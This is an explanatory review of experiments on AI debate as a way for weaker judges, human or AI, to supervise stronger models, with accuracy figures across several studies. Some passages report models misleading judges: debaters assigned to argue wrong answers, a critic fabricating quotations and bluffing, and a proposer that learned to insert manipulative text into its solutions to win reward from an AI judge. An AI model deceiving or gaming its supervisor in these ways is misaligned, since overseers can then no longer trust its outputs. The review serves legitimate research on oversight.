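A second possibility is to stop when neither side has anything new to add. This would avoid cutting off a useful argument or prolonging the debate with repetition, but someone has to decide what counts as new. Software can easily spot repeated quotations, which made up 35% of the material AI debaters quoted in the New York University experiment, compared with 3% for human debaters. Reworded arguments are harder to spot, and a losing debater has an incentive to keep rewording, so the debate would still need a maximum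 length. None of these experiments tested this rule.

The third option is to let the judge decide when to stop, as Michael and colleagues did in the Pashkov debate. The judge's score was log₂ of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to raise the logarithm by more than 0.05.

Take a judge who is 70% sure of one answer. Stopping now gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.881, leaving aside penalties already incurred. Whether to continue depends on how far the judge expects the next round to move that 70%:

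| Confidence after another round (equal chances) | Expected score before the new penalty | Expected gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 80% | −0.846 | 0.035 | Stop |
| 55% or 85% | −0.801 | 0.080 | Continue |

The two possible results must average 70% in both rows, because a judge who expected to end up more confident on average should already be more confident. The calculation covers only the next round, so a judge who expected a decisive argument later might continue in the first case too.

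The extra round would not change the verdict in either row, so the judge would be right 70% of the time with or without it. The round in the second row is worth holding only because the score also rewards judges for knowing how sure to be. A round can make the verdict more accurate only if it could change the judge's mind. For instance, if the judge expected to move to 45% or 95%, accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%.

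### Judges who stop too soon

Human debates in the New York University experiment lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had stopped too early in 33% of the mistaken verdicts. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In the other 8%, the judge switched to a different answer and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

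They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after a change of mind, or increasing the reward for being right. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates, so the 33% of mistakes behind this suggestion is only about eight debates. The figure also leaves out judges who stopped after one round and were right, so it doesn't show how much requiring an extra round would improve accuracy.

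Overconfidence could explain some of the early stopping. A judge who is 99% sure expects a score of −0.081 before penalties. The maximum is zero, so it seems to the judge that another round can improve the score by at most 0.081. If the judge is right only 90% of the time, there is much more to learn than the judge realizes. Michael and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

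### Why neither side may choose when to stop

After the opening statements in the Pashkov debate, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%. Debater B, who was defending the wrong answer, could see that figure. If B had been allowed to end the debate, B could have stopped there and won.

This advantage doesn't depend on having a good case. Suppose luck decides who wins each round, and the side that has won more rounds at the end wins the debate. One side may stop whenever it likes, up to a maximum number of rounds. It should stop as soon as it is ahead, and its chance of winning is then:

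| Maximum number of rounds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 9 | 75.4% |
| 99 | 92.0% |

If each side is equally likely to win any round, a side that can stop the debate whenever it is ahead has an advantage. With a maximum of three rounds, it wins half the time by winning the first round, and another one time in eight by losing the first and winning the next two. With no maximum, it is certain to get ahead eventually. Giving both sides the right to stop wouldn't help, because whoever won the first round would end the debate there.

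A high standard of proof limits how much a side can gain by controlling when the debate ends. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident in that side's case, updates correctly on everything, and rules for it only if confidence reaches 90%. If the case is false, the side can reach 90% at most one time in nine, however long the debate continues. But to update correctly, the judge has to allow for how the debaters choose what to show. The one-in-nine limit doesn't hold for a judge who takes their evidence at face value.

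### What another round adds

Khan and colleagues ran AI debates for up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger judge, stayed about as accurate. But in consultancies, accuracy rose with more rounds, perhaps because the judge could ask more questions. The measured advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on the number of rounds in each.

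It isn't clear why longer debates didn't help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on, but in their own tests, when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments during the debates, it rated the wrong side's as less convincing in later rounds. Khan and colleagues also think debaters with the right answer often failed to find the best quotations, which would have left them little to add in extra rounds. The six-round tests used only AI judges, and people may differ, since 44% of the human judges surveyed said more than three rounds would be useful.

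Other experiments with untrained debaters found equally little effect. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their proposer-critic debates, leaving only the proposer's answer and the critic's first comment. In the pairings of models where debate had helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same and accuracy did not measurably fall. For labelling a single answer, one independent critique worked as well as a full debate and required less computation.

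Rebuttals may still be useful in training. Once debaters have learned how to argue, removing a round only removes text, but during training the prospect of a reply affects which arguments are rewarded. Suppose a critic invents an error in a correct solution, and the judge believes it 60% of the time. If a rebuttal cuts that to 20%, inventing errors is rewarded only a third as often. A critic trained with rebuttals might therefore invent fewer errors, in which case removing rebuttals from a later test would change few verdicts. Elasky and colleagues also point out that rebuttals could give a model more varied arguments to learn from, a benefit their test couldn't detect.

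The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues give this idea some support. With their standard judge, letting the proposer rebut the critic brought no advantage. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, the rebuttal kept verdicts closer to the truth during training and made the proposer more accurate. A proposer trained under the weaker judge with a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

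The debaters didn't become more honest, though. Under the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations or accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and it kept doing so when the proposer could reply. The proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. The reward scheme helps explain why the critic persisted. It is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct and can gain something by bluffing, even if most bluffs fail.

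## Experiments with human judges

Whether a debate helps a judge find the right answer depends heavily on what the judge could have found out without it. In the first experiments on this, in 2022, judges could look at the evidence for a short time, and the arguments made no difference. Debate helped a great deal in later experiments, where judges couldn't see the evidence.

### No benefit in 2022

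The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read the stories and argued either for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

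The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each question. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw both sides' quotations, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations, so adding the arguments did not help. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but were no less accurate than the others.

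Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side had answered the other. Their next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a counter-argument to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. The 16 judges were the better half of a group of 32 who had taken part in a pilot. They could also abstain. Under the first scoring rule it paid to answer when at least 60% sure, and under the second when at least 75% sure. After the counter-arguments, the results were:

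| Worth answering if | Judges saw the story and | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them under the first rule, and 83% in both cases under the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of a significant improvement, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments at over 7 out of 10 on average.

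The judges in the comparison group already had quotations picked out by opposing writers, which are a large part of what a debate provides, and they could look up the passages themselves. The experiments therefore tested whether the debaters' own words add anything to the evidence they select, not whether two opposed advisers are better than one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, also found no overall advantage in two experiments with simple protocols, one of which resembled double consultancy.

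### Hiding the story

In the New York University experiment, Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions but didn't let judges see the story. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, acted as the debaters or the consultant.

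| Debaters or consultant | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debaters thought about 13% of the official answers were arguable or wrong, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge with full knowledge of the story would have scored about 92.5%.

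The last column uses the scoring rule from the Pashkov debate, which penalises both delay and misplaced confidence. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. Judges in the other three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost points for taking longer and for being confident in some of their wrong answers.

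Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so much less often. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. A judge who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could tell which answer was correct, but had no such clue when GPT-4 was honest. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. Debate probably had no advantage with GPT-4 because judges could catch its lies without an opponent's help, and GPT-4 would have been a poor opponent anyway.

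The researchers also read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Some judges also stopped too early. In consultancy, the most common problem, at 52%, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

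Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer of the first kind of mistake and better consultants to cause more of the last. That is plausible, but the 46% comes from only about eleven debates, and dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a better lie would have fooled the judge.

The comparison with consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed during the year. Checks that partly corrected for these changes still supported the main result. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael adds that the experiment covered only one kind of task.

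### Better AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used AI models for all the debaters and consultants, again with hidden QuALITY stories. They made the models more persuasive through best-of-16 sampling, which requires no training. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model that hadn't read the story chose the one a judge seemed most likely to accept. The debaters could use the verified quotations described earlier.

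Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training period. They chose those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They didn't select for accuracy, because nobody could check it on a question with no known answer. Each judge received 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People without any help scored 60%.

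Judges who read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters after each round. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and tended to be slightly less confident than they should have been.

In the New York University experiment, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, but here debate helped them when its successor, GPT-4-Turbo, did. Consultancy accuracy was almost the same in the two experiments, at 80% and 78%, while debate accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo debated better, but the later experiment also had different judges and a fixed number of rounds.

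Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness directly, though with AI judges. They made 20 debaters from four models by varying how much help each had in choosing or revising its arguments, and held a tournament. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those that won more often overall. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

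By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and so had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. In a debate, both sides search harder for persuasive material, and the story probably contains more of it for the right answer. If so, the debate result depends on having a text to quote. The result also comes from debaters that chose among their own drafts, and training can find strategies that such a search would miss.

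All these experiments used free-form debate, in which debaters can say anything within a length limit, so they don't test the guarantees that theorists have proved for stricter protocols. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine how far free-form debate can be used to supervise AI.

### Judges who already have an opinion

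Judges in the New York University debates rarely had strong views at the start, because the questions were about obscure science-fiction stories. In 91% of cases, their initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debate when the judge already believes something about the topic. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

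From 650 candidates they selected 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Each judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both, with scientific sources to cite, and judges could ask questions. They gave a verdict before and after:

| Judges' prior views | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
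|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges with mainstream views finished 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (71.1% against 55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, so almost half of the difference comes from the harm done by consultancy. Sceptics gained 7.0 points from debate, but they also improved with a consultant, and the difference between their two final scores was too small to rule out chance.

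In the consultancy sessions, judges often followed the consultant, whether the consultant argued for the right answer or the wrong one. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges were still right at the end. In another 83 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 75% of these judges switched to it. Debate misled judges less often. Among judges with mainstream views, the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

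Judges were overconfident after both protocols. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

In the conference version of the paper, people also judged claims about climate change. According to its abstract, debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The advantage was ten points on COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to four on climate. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as the judge. It scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people. When it was instructed to take on a human participant's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew this profile, it scored 78.5%.

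### Debating facts with no hidden text

For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in late 2025. They knew more than the judges about the topics, ten little-known scientific and technological developments, but had no secret source.

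Carro and colleagues wrote ten questions on each development and selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about it. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to get a narrower question wrong, such as whether US policy in the 1970s funded exploratory research or restricted an existing market. Each participant answered the narrower question, read a debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and answered again. Nobody judged more than one debate, so what people learned from one could not affect their judgment of another.

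Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among people who read a debate and judged it alone (p = 0.028). Among those who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4% on the second question, compared with 50.6% on the first, but this difference wasn't significant.

The percentages in the main result correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so the study shows that this group improved but not that it ended up better than chance. The nine-point gap between its final score and the consultancy group's is also too small to rule out luck.

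The group also started unusually low, at 41%, while every other group of human participants started between 50% and 52%. If some people guessed before the debate and guessed again after it, the group would tend to rise towards 50% without learning anything.

Two other groups provide a check on this, since they read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction for the number of tests. The percentages imply that the three groups together had about 324 people, whose pooled accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly above chance. A gain of around ten points is therefore a better estimate than the sixteen in the headline result.

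### Combining several judges

A majority vote of three judges might be more accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, 4.8 percentage points more than a single judge. With five judges, the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

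Shared errors remove this gain. If all three judges are wrong about the same questions, the majority is right only as often as any one of them. The majority can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, because those questions have a misleading feature. Each judge averages 60%, but the majority is right 97.2% of the time on the first half and 21.6% on the second, for an average of 59.4%.

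Carro and colleagues simulated group votes by combining verdicts they had already collected. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result for human judges in the study. The percentages imply 72 groups, so after the debate weighted voting was right in only two more groups than simple voting, 47 compared with 45.

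Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges too. Most of these already knew a good deal about the topics:

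| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. A judge that is right 90% of the time has little to gain from a debate, and half of what it reads is an argument for the wrong answer.

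To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers told some of them to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. The results were again mixed. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 52.3% to 50.8%. When Claude was told to hold the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so it is hard to say whether a judge that kept its belief was unconvinced or just following the instruction to hold it.

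Panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs tended to move towards the majority view. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was outnumbered after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the outnumbered judge adopted the majority's answer 54% of the time. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

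Outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's answer more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models, those who were wrong switched more often, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven. Judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds was responsible. Enlarging a panel without making it more varied brought no clear benefit. The assigned beliefs were one shared source of error, and seven copies of the same model probably have others.

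### Why the results differ

The human experiments that compared debate with consultancy look more alike when set side by side. The table leaves out the GPT-4 sessions from New York University, where debate had no advantage:

| Experiment | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
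| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 63% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 49% | 58% | 9 points |

The first figure in the second column is an estimate based on judges' starting probabilities, and the last two come from the debate groups before they read anything. Debate's lead over consultancy hardly varies, but debate's final accuracy ranges from 58% to 88%. Knowing that debate beats consultancy by ten points is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust a verdict.

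Hidden evidence is the most likely reason for the high scores. In the two experiments with a hidden story, judges began with almost no information, and the debaters could show them exact quotations that settled many questions. In the other two, judges already had beliefs, some of them wrong, and debaters had no hidden story from which to quote a decisive line. The results of Parrish and colleagues also fit this explanation, because their judges could see the story and the quotations without debate.

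But the experiments with hidden stories also had more practised judges. Those in New York judged repeatedly and learned the right answer after each debate, and Khan and colleagues trained theirs for weeks. The participants in the study by Carro and colleagues judged one debate each. Practice and talent can matter a lot. Together, the two best judges in New York judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. No experiment has yet varied only whether the evidence is hidden, so we can't say how much of the difference hiding the evidence explains.

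Debater skill alone can't explain the pattern. It could explain the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo on the same kind of question, but Claude Opus 4.5 is a far stronger model than either, and its debates produced the lowest accuracy in the table. Skill may help the honest side most when a skilled debater can find something verifiable.

The strength of a judge's prior belief matters more than its direction. Mainstream and sceptical judges gained almost equally from debates about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues also grouped judges by their initial confidence, and found that debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence, and 33% with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that unsure judges gained about four points more than confident ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

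A low starting accuracy affects the gain more than the final accuracy. Judges who start at 41% can improve by 16 points and still be wrong 42% of the time, while an AI judge that starts at 93% can improve by at most seven points. Gains are therefore a poor basis for comparing experiments, and this partly explains why people seemed to benefit more than AI judges.

### What a verdict is worth at 60% accuracy

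A judge who is right 60% of the time is too unreliable to settle an important question with a single verdict. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the one the judge picks is now 60% likely to be correct.

A verdict from a judge who is right 60% of the time shouldn't overturn good evidence from elsewhere. Suppose that evidence makes answer A 80% likely, and the judge, who is equally accurate whichever answer is right, chooses B. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so A is still 73% likely. If the judge were right 88% of the time, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the same verdict would make B 65% likely.

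Repeating the debate helps only if the judges' errors are independent. If both sides start out equally likely to be right, one side would need six more verdicts than the other to become more than 90% likely to be right. Verdicts from similar judges reading similar arguments would be weaker evidence.

When Carro and colleagues counted only verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but just 28% of verdicts met that standard.

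## Experiments with AI judges and with training on their verdicts

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can give. The New York University experiment produced 413 sessions in about seven months. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, their AI judge voted eight times on each solution, so even 10,000 solutions would have required 80,000 votes. A single attempt at a long task can also be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and no person could read that much each time. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect developers to have each generation of AI systems judge the training of the next.

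### Nine tasks with weaker judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Another five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

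Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. It did less well against a judge who simply answered alone. With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the five sets with nothing hidden, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
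| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The two judges of intermediate strength provide the best evidence on supervising a stronger system, and they gained little or nothing from the debates. One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments.

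Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. In consultancy, the judge believed the adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. But the two procedures would still differ as training methods, because consultancy would have rewarded the model for most of its mistakes.

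### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used newer models and tried to work out when debate helps. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, compared with consultancy:

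| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
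| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. About half of the Qwen3.5-122B gain disappears when the judge gets the shorter prompt described earlier. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the puzzles with that prompt, so the puzzle gains may also depend partly on the prompt's wording.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, gives an example. A program had to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total *s*. The program treated any total of at least *n* as possible. The judge heard only the proposer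 at first, worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the two end points as 1, which makes 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge confirmed this and changed its verdict, which required only checking one small case rather than knowing how to write a correct program.

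Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. One is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two, so that ability alone isn't enough. In those two pairs, the judge, seeing only the answer, did about as well as the critic, so the critic had little to add.

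The judge must also test the critic's claims rather than repeat them. The last column of the table shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. Adding a critic made the two unsuccessful judges do this less often. In one debate, the critic correctly told gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when its input was zero. In its table of checks, the judge wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and it confidently overruled the critic.

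Five pairs of models are too few to establish these conditions. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so either could explain the result, as could a general lack of ability. The figures for checking also leave out the judge's mistakes. In a June 2026 update to the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think their judges were often accepting the critic's view without checking it. If so, the successful judges were accurate largely because they had good critics.

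The update also added mathematics. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But consultancy was a weak competitor, as the macro-F1 scores for mathematics show:

| Debaters / judge | Judge saw only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
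| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its answer (consultancy) than when they saw the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate only made up for that loss. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat seeing the answer alone by only about 5. On programs and puzzles, debate beat seeing the answer alone by more, 15 to 19 points in the three successful pairs.

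A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an elaborate grading tool than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates weren't adversarial, so their results provide little evidence about a critic who is trying to win.

### A little checking can mislead

Judges who check claims can still go wrong if they can check only a few. In a small experiment with Llama models, debaters argued about invented countries described in a text that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model whether particular statements matched the text. A judge with 70 billion parameters chose the wrong side in 1.9% of debates when it could ask no questions, 9.4% when it could ask two, and 5.3% when it could ask five. It made no mistakes with twenty questions, but that test covered only 39 debates. A smaller judge also did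 worse with two questions than with none.

Sometimes the model answering the questions denied a broadly true statement, which unfairly damaged the honest side. That is a fault in the experiment as much as in debate. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument, which can also happen with verified quotations.

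### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) how well supervision would work as the supervised model became more capable relative to its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

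On TruthfulQA, a question set that tests truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Results were similar on two other question sets, while on a fourth, capability had little relationship to performance in either role. This is encouraging because judges could improve without debaters becoming harder to judge.

Engels and colleagues then imagined a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated a 51.7% chance that every step would succeed with debate, compared with between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of oversight. Debate's chance of success is lower for stronger systems. These debaters had not trained on the judge's verdicts.

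### What happens when debaters train

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts may learn what the judge gets wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early test on a reading-comprehension task. Training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

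The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues did test that. The proposer and critic debated competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

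If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another on the true answers. The peak results on problems kept out of training were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

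Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. After the peak, the proposer trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, it had learned to put manipulative text in almost every solution. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

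That stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop. Two other changes, asking the judge to compare pairs of solutions and making the proposer number its steps, gave worse results than the ordinary judge with no critic.

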